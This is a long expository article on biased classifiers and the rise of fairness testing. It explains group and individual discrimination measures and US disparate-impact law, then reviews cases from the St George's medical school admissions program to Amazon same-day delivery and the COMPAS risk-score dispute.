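# Cases of biased classifiers and the rise of fairness testing

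## Biased classifiers and the two ways of measuring discrimination

A classifier is a program that gives each case a category or score, such as "high risk" or "invite to interview". Universities, courts, employers, hospitals, lenders and welfare offices have used classifiers to sort people since the 1980s, and journalists, regulators and researchers have repeatedly found programs that treated some groups worse than others. These findings led to fairness testing, which runs software on chosen or generated inputs to find and measure discrimination.

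Fairness testers measure discrimination in two ways. One is a gap between groups, such as a lower approval rate for Black applicants than for white ones. The other is a difference in treatment between two people who are alike except for race, sex or a similar trait. A program can fail badly on either measure and score perfectly on the other.

### How a classifier learns, and how bias gets in

Some classifiers are rules written by a person, but most now learn from records. A bank, for example, might have a table of 10,000 past borrowers, with one row for each. The columns list income, savings, job and postcode, and a last column, the label, records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A learning program searches for the combination of columns that best separates the two outcomes. The bank then applies that pattern to new applicants, whose outcomes are not yet known. The result is usually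 a probability of repayment, and the bank picks the threshold above which it lends.

The program learns from the examples which columns matter, without being told in advance, as Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. In the final step, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) call a "leap of faith" in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the institution has to decide as if each person will follow the aggregate pattern.

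Bias can enter at several points. The training examples may include few members of some group, even without a sampling mistake. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that a group making up 5% of the population will make up 5% of a perfectly representative sample, and the model will probably still be less reliable for that group.

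The labels may be biased. If they record human judgements rather than facts, the program learns those judgements. Barocas and Selbst imagine an employer who has consistently rejected applicants from women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A program that learns from those decisions will reject such applicants too.

The target a classifier is trained to predict may be a bad choice. Whether someone is a "good employee" can't be measured directly, so somebody has to pick a measurable stand-in. Suresh and Guttag mention arrest as a stand-in for crime, and prescribed pain medication as a stand-in for a patient's pain. If police arrest one group more readily than others for the same conduct, even a classifier that predicts arrests very accurately will overstate that group's share of crime.

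Bias can also enter through proxies, which are inputs that the law does not protect but that correlate with traits it does. Evolv, which sold employers a tool for predicting which staff would quit, found that the distance between an employee's home and workplace was one of its best predictors. Because of residential segregation in the US, that distance can also correlate with race. Barocas and Selbst report that Evolv dropped it for this reason but that other companies kept using it.

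The remedy depends on which of these is at work. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects many more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a program that learned from human ratings of job candidates and rarely picks women. He also collects many more examples of women, but nothing changes because their ratings are biased in the same way.

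Proxies are harder still to deal with, because a proxy may predict accurately. Barocas and Selbst describe such models as "too good" because they pick up real differences in how society has distributed the trait the employer wants. Deleting the race or sex column doesn't help much, since the other columns may still contain information about group membership. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this "redundant encoding" and cites a study that inferred whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends on Facebook. Deleting his own answer would not have hidden it. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) argue that a firm can discriminate by proxy without meaning to, knowing only that some neutral-looking practice produces good results.

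### What US law forbids

The law forbids or restricts unequal treatment based on protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex or age. American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines disparate treatment as intentional harm based on a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking policy does disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where the company's job criteria screened out Black applicants but had little to do with job performance.

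A statistical gap opens a disparate-impact case but does not settle it, because the gap must also be unjustified. Suppose an employer requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall, and rejected applicants show that the rule excludes far more women than men. The employer answers that workers need to reach the shelves. The applicants can still win if they show that a less discriminatory alternative, such as providing a step stool, would work. Under a rough threshold in EEOC regulations, the initial gap generally has to be large enough that a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most selected group.

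Federal agencies have been retreating from disparate-impact theory since 2025, when an executive order made it a low priority. By December of that year the EEOC was reportedly ending its disparate-impact investigations (Smith, 2025, *Compliance Roundup*). In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from the federal credit rules (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still bars employment practices with an unjustified disparate impact, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it.

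### Comparing groups

Group discrimination is a difference between groups in how often they get a given decision or a given kind of error. For decisions, *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) measures it as the highest approval rate of any group minus the lowest. If a bank lends to 40% of applicants over forty and 30% of those under forty, the gap is 10 percentage points. If the tester considers age and race together, each combination is a separate group (older Black applicants, younger Black applicants and so on). The score is still the highest rate minus the lowest, so groups with rates in between don't affect it.

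The same gap in percentage points can pass or fail the EEOC's 80% yardstick, which is based on the ratio between two rates. Rates of 30% and 40% have a ratio of 75%, which fails. Rates of 80% and 90% are also 10 points apart, but their ratio is 89%, which passes.

The most common measure of errors is the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the program wrongly flags as having it. Suppose a lender uses a program to flag likely defaulters, and each of two groups contains 1,000 people who would repay. If the program flags 200 of them in one group and 100 in the other, the false positive rates are 20% and 10%. Anyone with the list of decisions can calculate approval rates, but calculating a false positive rate also requires knowing the outcomes, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

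An organization can also fairly easily discriminate while keeping approval rates equal. Galhotra and colleagues describe a bank that lends to the 30% of one group with the most savings and to a random 30% of the other. The approval rates are equal, but the bank treats the two groups differently. Dwork and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority to justify ignoring that minority later.

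### Comparing individuals

Individual discrimination occurs when two cases that are alike in everything but a protected attribute receive different decisions. Testers look for it with a paired test, in which they submit a loan application, change only the applicant's race or sex, submit it again and compare the decisions. With software this is a clean experiment, because nothing else about the applicant has to change between runs. Testers also don't need to know whether the applicant deserved the loan, because the two decisions should match either way.

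An input whose decision flips in this way is a discriminatory instance. Galhotra and colleagues define the causal discrimination score as the share of all possible inputs that are discriminatory instances. Their testing program, Themis, estimates this score by generating inputs at random.

Dwork and colleagues had already proposed something more general. Their principle is that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, and they state it as an inequality. Let *d(x, y)* be the distance between two people, where zero means that they are equivalent for the task at hand and one means that they are as different as can be. Let *M(x)* be the classifier's output for person *x*, expressed as probabilities of each decision. The condition is

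*D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)*

for every pair of people, where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. With only two possible decisions, *D* can simply be the difference between the two chances of approval. If two applicants are at distance 0.1, then, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A paired test checks a special case. It puts people who differ only in race at distance zero, so their chances have to be identical, and it has nothing to say about any other pair.

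Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying access to a suitable measure of the distance between people is among the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagine a regulator imposing one or a civil rights organisation proposing one, and they want it to be public and open to revision. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two job applicants with a year's experience each, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. Someone still has to decide how far apart they are and whether either is closer to some third applicant. An expert might manage a few such judgements, but a pool of 10,000 applicants contains about 50 million pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that for large populations even writing down an appropriate measure could be infeasible.

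Existing metrics don't solve this problem. Dwork and colleagues give credit scores as an example of a metric already in use, but a score that understates one group's creditworthiness would make unequal treatment look like fair treatment of dissimilar people. They think that machine learning could help to estimate distances within a group, but that comparisons across groups, on which a finding of discrimination depends, may need human insight. This difficulty is probably the best argument for the paired test, which requires people to agree only that race alone should make no difference.

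### Two loan rules

A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. A bank has 100 applicants from a green group and 100 from a purple group. Half of each group earns less than the bank's cutoff.

The bank lends to greens who earn less than the cutoff and to purples who earn more, and refuses everyone else. Fifty greens and fifty purples get loans, so the gap between the groups is zero. But changing only the group in any of the 200 files flips the decision, so every applicant is a discriminatory instance. The rule favours each group in half the cases, so the two biases cancel in the totals.

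Under a postcode rule, the bank ignores both income and group and lends to everyone who lives in the north of the city. Eighty of the greens and thirty of the purples live there, so the approval rates are 80% and 30%. But a paired test finds no discrimination, because changing the group on a file while keeping the same address never changes the decision.

| Rule | Greens approved | Purples approved | Gap | Discriminatory instances |
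|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 points | 200 of 200 |
| Postcode rule | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50 points | 0 of 200 |

A theorem in *Fairness Testing* states that the group gap can never exceed the causal discrimination score, but it holds only over all possible inputs, with each combination counted once. Four combinations matter for the postcode rule: green and north, green and south, purple and north, purple and south. Half the green combinations get the loan and so do half the purple ones, so the gap is zero, as the theorem requires. The 50-point gap appears only when real people apply, because they are not spread evenly across the city. Galhotra and colleagues call a score computed on such a partial set of inputs "apparent discrimination" and consider it important to measure. But a tester who feeds the program random combinations, without knowing who lives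 where, will find no discrimination on either measure.

Whether the postcode rule meets Dwork and colleagues' condition depends on the distance between a northerner and a southerner. If the distance is one, the rule is fair by their definition, despite its 50-point gap. If addresses don't help predict repayment and the distance is therefore zero, the rule violates the condition for every pair of a northerner and a southerner. Dwork and colleagues also proved how large a gap their condition can permit. The limit is the smallest average distance within a pair that any matching of greens with purples can achieve. Here thirty pairs can be matched within the north and twenty within the south, which leaves fifty pairs with one person from each side. If the distance is one between north and south and zero within each, the average is 0.5, so the limit is exactly the 50 points that the postcode rule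 produces.

The income rule roughly corresponds to disparate treatment and the postcode rule to disparate impact, but intent complicates this. A banker who picks the northern postcode because few purples live there is discriminating on purpose, yet a paired test that changes only the group won't detect it. This kind of discrimination is redlining, the old practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives in them. Some later definitions, such as counterfactual fairness, are meant to detect it by letting the postcode change along with the group.

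Both banks are imaginary, and a test that works on an imaginary bank may not work on a real one. The evidence has to come from real cases. A system counts as a case here only if an organisation used it or came close to using it, somebody documented a disparity in its results, and a traceable consequence followed, such as a refused place, a lawsuit or the withdrawal of the program. A skewed model that a researcher trained on a public dataset, but that nobody used to make decisions about people, does not count.

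## The St George's admissions program and paired testing, 1979–2013

The earliest well-documented case began in the 1970s at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, wrote a program to screen application forms. About 2,000 people a year applied for 150 places. The school rejected three-quarters of them on the form alone and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, so the first screening largely determined an applicant's chances.

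Franglen was an admissions assessor. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues sorted the forms and wrote rules to imitate their decisions. He mainly wanted to save time, but also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. In 1979 the computer and the assessors graded the same applicants. Lowry and Macpherson reported in *A blot on the profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that Franglen had adjusted the program until its scores correlated 90–95% with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the first screening.

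The 90–95% correlation was a poor reason to trust the program, because it measured only how closely the program copied the panel. If the panel marked down applicants with foreign names, a program that ignored names would have matched the panel less well, and further tuning would have moved it back towards the panel's bias. IEEE Spectrum reports the 90–95% as the share of cases in which the program and panel agreed, not as a correlation. By that measure, a program that rejected every applicant would have agreed with the panel in about 75% of cases.

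The national application form did not ask about race. The school used surname and place of birth as proxies to label applicants "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian", and the program used that label directly in calculating the score. A Black applicant named Smith who was born in London would presumably have been labeled Caucasian.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the case under the heading "Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem". Franglen worked out the program's rules and wrote them by hand, so it was not machine learning in today's sense. But it had the same fault, because he treated past decisions as the correct answers, as a learning program would with the files of Barocas and Selbst's imaginary employer. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil uses St George's to make this point in *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (Cato Unbound, 2017), arguing that algorithms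 "embed historical practices and patterns".

### The warnings and Collier's test

One advantage of a hand-written rule is that people can read it. Several people at St George's knew about this one years before anyone stopped it. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review in which staff noticed that the program weighted names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

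In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, warned his line manager that the program discriminated. According to an internal memo, the manager told him to keep the matter confidential, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". The memo appears to contradict the school's later statement, reported in *Figure it out* (Younge 1995), that it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point when it reviewed the program.

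Joe Collier was a clinical pharmacologist and senior lecturer at the school who had worked on discrimination for years. In a 2020 blog post, *A Racist Episode*, he recalled noticing a handwritten number on each form when he interviewed applicants. He wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school selected students, and got one reply, which did not address his concerns. The dean also told him in a corridor that Collier would not understand the computer program.

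In November 1986 Collier happened to walk past an open office door while Evans was entering applications, and he saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the current applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. With the same applicant entered as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Higher scores counted against applicants, and Evans explained that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second. Franglen came into the room during this and answered "It used to be worse" when Collier told him that the program was illegal.

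This was a paired test. Its one flaw was that Collier changed race and sex at once, so Collier could not tell from the 18-point difference how much each contributed. The official inquiry later provided the breakdown. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points and that being a woman worsened it by 3 on average, for a total of 18. If the two penalties add, the same applicant would have scored 22 as a Caucasian woman and 34 as a non-Caucasian man. Evans had also told Collier that the program weighed race much more heavily than sex.

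The match supports Collier's account, though he published his numbers 34 years after the event and long after the inquiry had reported, so they may not be fully independent of it. Collier writes that the program added points to the scores of applicants it disfavoured, while IEEE Spectrum reports that it subtracted them. One of them must have the direction wrong, but both describe the same applicants as disadvantaged.

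### What the Commission found

The next day Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at the school, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced British law on race discrimination. A single test had shown that the program used race and sex, but not how many people this affected. The Commission investigated and, in a report published on 25 February 1988, found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or race. Younge describes the 60 as non-Caucasian candidates in a single year.

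The sixty people who lost an interview were 3% of the 2,000 applicants, but the school interviewed only about 500 people. If the sixty had been interviewed and had done as well as everyone else, about 40 of them would have received offers. The 3% figure also understates how often the program would have failed a paired test, because it leaves out discriminatory instances among people who got interviews, such as a white man who would have lost his if Evans had entered him as a non-Caucasian woman.

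The school faced mild consequences. The Commission decided not to serve a non-discrimination notice, a formal sanction under the Race Relations Act. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, 1988). The school scrapped the program, tried to contact people the program might have harmed, and offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. If the estimate of sixty held for each of the roughly four years in which the program did all the screening, up to 240 people lost an interview.

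The two men who reported the program arguably suffered more for it. Collier writes that colleagues ostracised him and told him he had forfeited any chance of a professorship, although he became a professor several years later and eventually received a public apology. Burke never became a professor, according to Gulliver's *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine* (2019). The school gave him an honorary award in 2022 (City St George's, *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych*).

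The Commission also recommended that staff at other schools find out what any selection program they use contains, and that no one person have sole responsibility for any stage of selection. It wanted the national application form to ask about racial origin, because otherwise nobody could compare the racial makeup of a school's applicants with that of the students it accepted. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minority applicants required identifying them. The national admissions bodies began to record applicants' race in about 1990.

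### Why the school looked fair

St George's admitted more minority students than most of its peers. Shortly before the scandal, Burke and Collier counted the names of students taking their final examinations at 11 London medical schools in 1982, 1983 and 1984, classing a name as European whenever they were in doubt. At St George's, 12% of the names were non-European, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Gulliver reports that only the Royal Free had a higher share.

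Timing is part of the explanation. A British medical degree usually takes five years, so the human panel had chosen most of these students before the program took over the screening in 1982. But the panel presumably had the same bias, since the program copied it, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

Younge gives another reason the bias went unnoticed. Many minority students were marked down in screening and passed over, but later got in on their grades through clearing, the process by which British universities fill their remaining places once exam results are out. Of the non-Caucasian students at St George's, 37% had come in this way, compared with 11% of the Caucasian students. Anyone who looked only at the student body would have seen a diverse school and had no reason to inspect the program.

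The share of minority students is also weak evidence of how a school treated minority applicants without the share of applicants who were from minorities, which nobody had. A school that attracts many minority applicants can treat them badly and still end up with more minority students than a school that attracts few. The other London schools may have treated minority applicants even worse, which is why Lowry and Macpherson found the comparison "more worrying than reassuring".

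Later evidence suggests that they were right to worry. In 1995 *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* reported that minority applicants did significantly less well at 12 of 28 British medical schools, although the disadvantage had shrunk since 1986. Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which would be expected if selectors were judging ethnicity from names, as Franglen's program did. Most of these schools faced no inquiry like the one at St George's, where the bias was written into a program as points and one person at a keyboard could demonstrate it.

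### Paired tests on people

A human selector will notice if the same form comes back with only the sex and race changed. Tests of human decisions therefore have to use two applicants who are similar but not identical. Fair-housing groups send a Black tester and a white tester with similar finances to ask about the same home. In audit studies of hiring, researchers have sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews.

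The testers in a pair are hard to match. Researchers choose testers of similar height, weight, age and dialect, and train them for days to interview alike, but critics such as the economist James Heckman doubt that this removes every difference an employer might notice. The testers also know the purpose of the study and may act, consciously or not, in ways that confirm what they expect. Because testers are expensive, researchers can afford only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can distort the result.

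Fictitious written applications avoid much of this. British researchers were sending them out by 1970, although some early studies did not fully match the skills of the two groups. In the best-known study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago. They adapted these from real résumés on job-search websites and sorted them into higher and lower quality. Most employers received two résumés of each quality. In each pair, one was randomly assigned a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

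Bertrand and Mullainathan chose first names from Massachusetts birth records that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records, because many people did not recognise them as Black names.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The gap was worth about as much as eight extra years of experience. The lower rate is only 67% of the higher one, well under the EEOC's 80% yardstick. Better qualifications didn't close the gap, and in fact it was wider among the stronger résumés:

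| Names | Lower-quality résumés | Higher-quality résumés | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.50% | 10.79% | 9.65% |
| Black | 6.19% | 6.70% | 6.45% |

The results for individual adverts show why researchers need so many applications to test human decision-makers for bias. In 83% of cases the employer called nobody. Of the 220 adverts with at least one callback, employers favoured the white names in 111 and the Black names in 46, and treated the two equally in 63. The 46 are weak evidence of bias against white applicants, because the résumés sent to any one employer differed in more than the name, and some callbacks were surely luck. Random assignment evens out such differences over thousands of résumés, so the average gap is solid evidence of discrimination in this market, but a single employer's result proves very little. Collier needed only one file, because he could submit the identical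 application twice to a program that applied fixed rules. From 2015 researchers wrote software that generates such pairs automatically.

Résumé studies also change a name rather than race itself, a problem Collier did not have. An employer might infer social class from a name like Lakisha. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who had given it to their children, and found little relationship. They also acknowledge that a callback is not a job offer, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that newspaper adverts are only one way of finding work.

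### Searching for names online

By the 2010s researchers were also using names to test software. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that a Google search for her own name brought up an advert reading "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records and had no arrest record for her. Searches for Jill Schneider and Jill Foley brought up neutral adverts from the same company, although it had arrest records under both names.

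To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, compiled 63 first names, about half of them from Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. The adverts appeared only when a search matched a full name that the advertiser had bid on, and those were probably names of real people, so she collected real full names from the web, for example by searching for "Ebony PhD". Where she found a photograph, she also recorded the person's apparent race, which confirmed that the first names predicted it well. She then searched for the resulting 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google's adverts.

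For first names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, adverts suggesting an arrest came up in 81–86% of searches on one site and 92–95% on the other. For names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the word "arrest" appeared in 23–29% of searches on one site and 0–60% on the other. The overall difference was smaller. On the site with more adverts, a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest. One exception was Dustin, a name given mostly to white babies, which brought up such adverts in 81% of searches on one site and all searches on the other.

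Sweeney's method is a looser paired test than Collier's. The people named Ebony and Jill in her study had different surnames and online histories, either of which might affect which adverts appeared, so her evidence is a difference between groups of names. The harm is also harder to identify than a refused interview. Sweeney describes a job applicant whose name brings up an advert suggesting an arrest, while the rivals' names do not. US employment law would not help the applicant unless they had an arrest record and could prove that the employer had used the advert or the company's information.

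Sweeney also could not tell from outside who was responsible. Advertisers gave Google the names to match, one or more versions of the text and a price per click, and Google's system selected what to show. Instant Checkmate said that it had supplied the same texts for groups of surnames, without regard to first names. If that is true, the difference arose in Google's delivery system. If people clicked on "arrested" more often when the name sounded Black, a system that showed the most-clicked text more often could have produced the difference without anyone intending it. The adverts would then have reproduced the prejudices of the people searching, much as Franglen's program reproduced those of the panel. Sweeney could not test this explanation because she did not have Google's click records.

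## Same-day delivery and the COMPAS dispute of 2016

In 2016 two news organisations, Bloomberg and ProPublica, each obtained a full list of a system's decisions and compared them with race, whereas Sweeney had known only which adverts came up in her own searches. Bloomberg mapped where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. ProPublica checked the scores of COMPAS, a program that predicts which defendants will commit new crimes. Neither system took race as an input, so any disparity had to have another source. Galhotra and colleagues cite both cases as reasons for testing software with Themis.

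### Which neighbourhoods got same-day delivery

Amazon launched free same-day delivery in 2015 as a perk of Prime membership, which then cost $99 a year. Within a year it offered the service in 27 American metropolitan areas, though not in every part of each.

Bloomberg came across the story by accident in November 2015, when David Ingold, a graphics artist, and Spencer Soper, a reporter, wanted to know how many people Amazon's same-day delivery reached. Amazon's website showed shoppers only whether their own ZIP code qualified, but the page's source code contained the full list of eligible ZIP codes, according to Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016). Ingold had worked in Chicago and noticed that the South Side was missing. His team then laid the delivery areas over census data and calculated the share of each racial group living inside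 them.

Results published on 21 April 2016 showed that in Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with Amazon's same-day delivery, a finding quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Amazon Prime or Amazon Redline?* (2016). Darrow (2016) reported in *Amazon Prime Relents on Same-Day Delivery to Roxbury* that in Chicago the service covered about 2.2 million people but left out about half a million on the predominantly Black South Side. In New York Amazon left out only the borough of the Bronx. In Boston it left out only Roxbury, which was about 59% Black and 15% white, although every ZIP code bordering Roxbury had the service.

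Amazon said that race played no role. It said it had drawn the boundaries based on the concentration of Prime members, the distance to its warehouses and whether it could find delivery firms to serve an area. Some of the evidence supports this. *Amazon offers same-day delivery to every Boston neighborhood, except Roxbury* (*Boston.com*, 2016) noted that Amazon served Mattapan, a Boston neighbourhood that was 85% African-American. A follow-up story by Bloomberg reported that Amazon served all of Philadelphia, Seattle and San Francisco.

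Distance is a poor explanation for Roxbury's exclusion, though, since Amazon's vans were already delivering on all sides of it. An Amazon vice-president called the neighbourhood an "anomaly". Amazon refused to give the reporters data on where its members and warehouses were, so outsiders could not check whether the three criteria produced the map, or how much of the choice Amazon had left to software.

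Even if the concentration of members did explain where Amazon offered the service, it can act as a proxy for race in a segregated city. Low membership also tends to reinforce itself. Amazon said that service would follow once more neighbours joined, but people in Roxbury had less reason to join because they would have got less for their $99 than people across the street. The result resembles the imaginary bank's postcode rule.

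Bloomberg counted residents rather than Prime members. If few people on the South Side belonged to Prime, then fewer than half a million people lost a service they were paying for. Members who did live there still paid full price without getting same-day delivery.

Amazon reversed course within about two weeks, without an order from any regulator or court. On 26 April Boston's mayor announced that Roxbury would get the service, three hours after his office had said that Amazon would not change its position. Letters dated 29 April promised it to the Bronx and the South Side, after Congressman Bobby Rush had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (Vanian, 2016) reports that by 6 May Amazon had promised to cover every ZIP code in all 27 areas.

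A similar pattern returned in Washington in June 2022, when Amazon stopped sending its own vans to two ZIP codes east of the Anacostia River and left their Prime deliveries to slower carriers. The share of packages that arrived there within two days fell from over 72% in 2021 to about 25% in 2023, while the citywide share rose to more than 74%. These numbers come from the lawsuit described in the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*. Both ZIP codes are predominantly Black, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit*, and Amazon responded to the suit by offering to work with the city to reduce crime there.

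The attorney general sued Amazon for hiding the change from about 48,000 members who were still paying the full price, not for race discrimination. He accepted that Amazon could change its operations. The local blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026) reported in *DC AG* on 1 October that Amazon had ended the exclusion in April 2026 and agreed to pay $8.25 million, of which $7.25 million goes back to members. Amazon may still exclude areas if it tells customers.

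### What COMPAS takes in and puts out

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a much harder case, because Northpointe, the company that sold it, had a serious argument that the tool was fair. Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, founded Northpointe with Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan and had built a system for classifying the prisoners in his jail.

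COMPAS starts from 137 questions, none of which asks about race. Defendants answer some of them, and staff fill in others from criminal records. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the questions include whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that a hungry person has a right to steal.

Most of the 137 answers do not affect the risk score. Northpointe, by then renamed equivant, explained in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority concern a person's needs, such as drug treatment. The company kept the formula for the risk score secret, but told ProPublica that it included education and whether the defendant had a job. Brennan conceded that it was hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, because leaving them out makes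 the predictions less accurate. Barocas and Selbst described this problem of accurate proxies.

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, every defendant received at least three scores, for the risk of committing any new crime, committing a violent crime and failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores are deciles, which rank a person against a reference group, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

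Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. It was mainly meant to help officials decide how closely to supervise people and what treatment to give them. Broward County adopted it in 2008 to relieve crowded jails by helping judges identify defendants they could safely release before trial. Wisconsin went further and attached the scores to the reports that judges read before sentencing.

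There is good evidence that a COMPAS score affected at least one sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in a county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. After Brennan testified on appeal, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that originally if he had not had the score.

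### ProPublica's study of Broward County

ProPublica chose Broward because it was a large county that used COMPAS and because Florida has strong public-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. The sheriff's office gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and ProPublica kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It then looked up each person's later record by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

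ProPublica's reporters counted someone as a reoffender if police booked them into jail for a new crime within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people. They treated any medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe wrote in its guide for practitioners that such scores attract more interest from supervising agencies than low ones.

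| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share not flagged among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not. The program overstated the risk of many Black defendants and understated that of many white ones. The score for violent crime had a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. It was also a much worse predictor, as only 20% of the people it flagged went on to commit a violent crime.

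ProPublica illustrated the finding with pairs of defendants. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS scored her 8. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted tools worth about the same and had already served five years for armed robbery, and COMPAS scored him 3. Prater reoffended and Borden did not. These pairs prove little, because the defendants differed in more than race. Borden was 23 years younger than Prater, and Larson and colleagues themselves found that age was the strongest predictor of a high score.

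Larson and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a medium or high score when the other factors stay the same. They controlled for age, sex, prior crimes, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score for general reoffending, and 77% more likely to get one for violent reoffending.

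Those two percentages compare probabilities. The differences in odds are larger, at 61% and 93%. The 45% applies only to the model's baseline defendant, a man between 25 and 45 with no prior crimes who faces a felony charge and does not reoffend. Under the model, his chance of a medium or high score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. For a white defendant with a 60% chance, the same difference in odds would give an otherwise identical Black defendant a 71% chance, which is only 18% higher.

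Since COMPAS does not take race as an input, the regression cannot have measured the effect of race on the formula. It must have reflected other differences between the groups, such as employment and education, which COMPAS uses and the regression left out. Some of the effect may also come from rough controls. For example, the regression used only three age bands, so it treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age.

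### The replies

Northpointe replied in July 2016 that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge reading a score does not yet know whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs to know how often defendants with high scores reoffend, not the error rate among those who turned out not to. COMPAS treated the races about equally by this measure, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants it flagged reoffended.

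That September, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp came to a similar conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They thought ProPublica's article could ruin a rare chance to send fewer people to prison, though they did not endorse COMPAS or its use in sentencing. They believed that risk scores predict better than unaided professional judgement and might reduce the bias already in the justice system.

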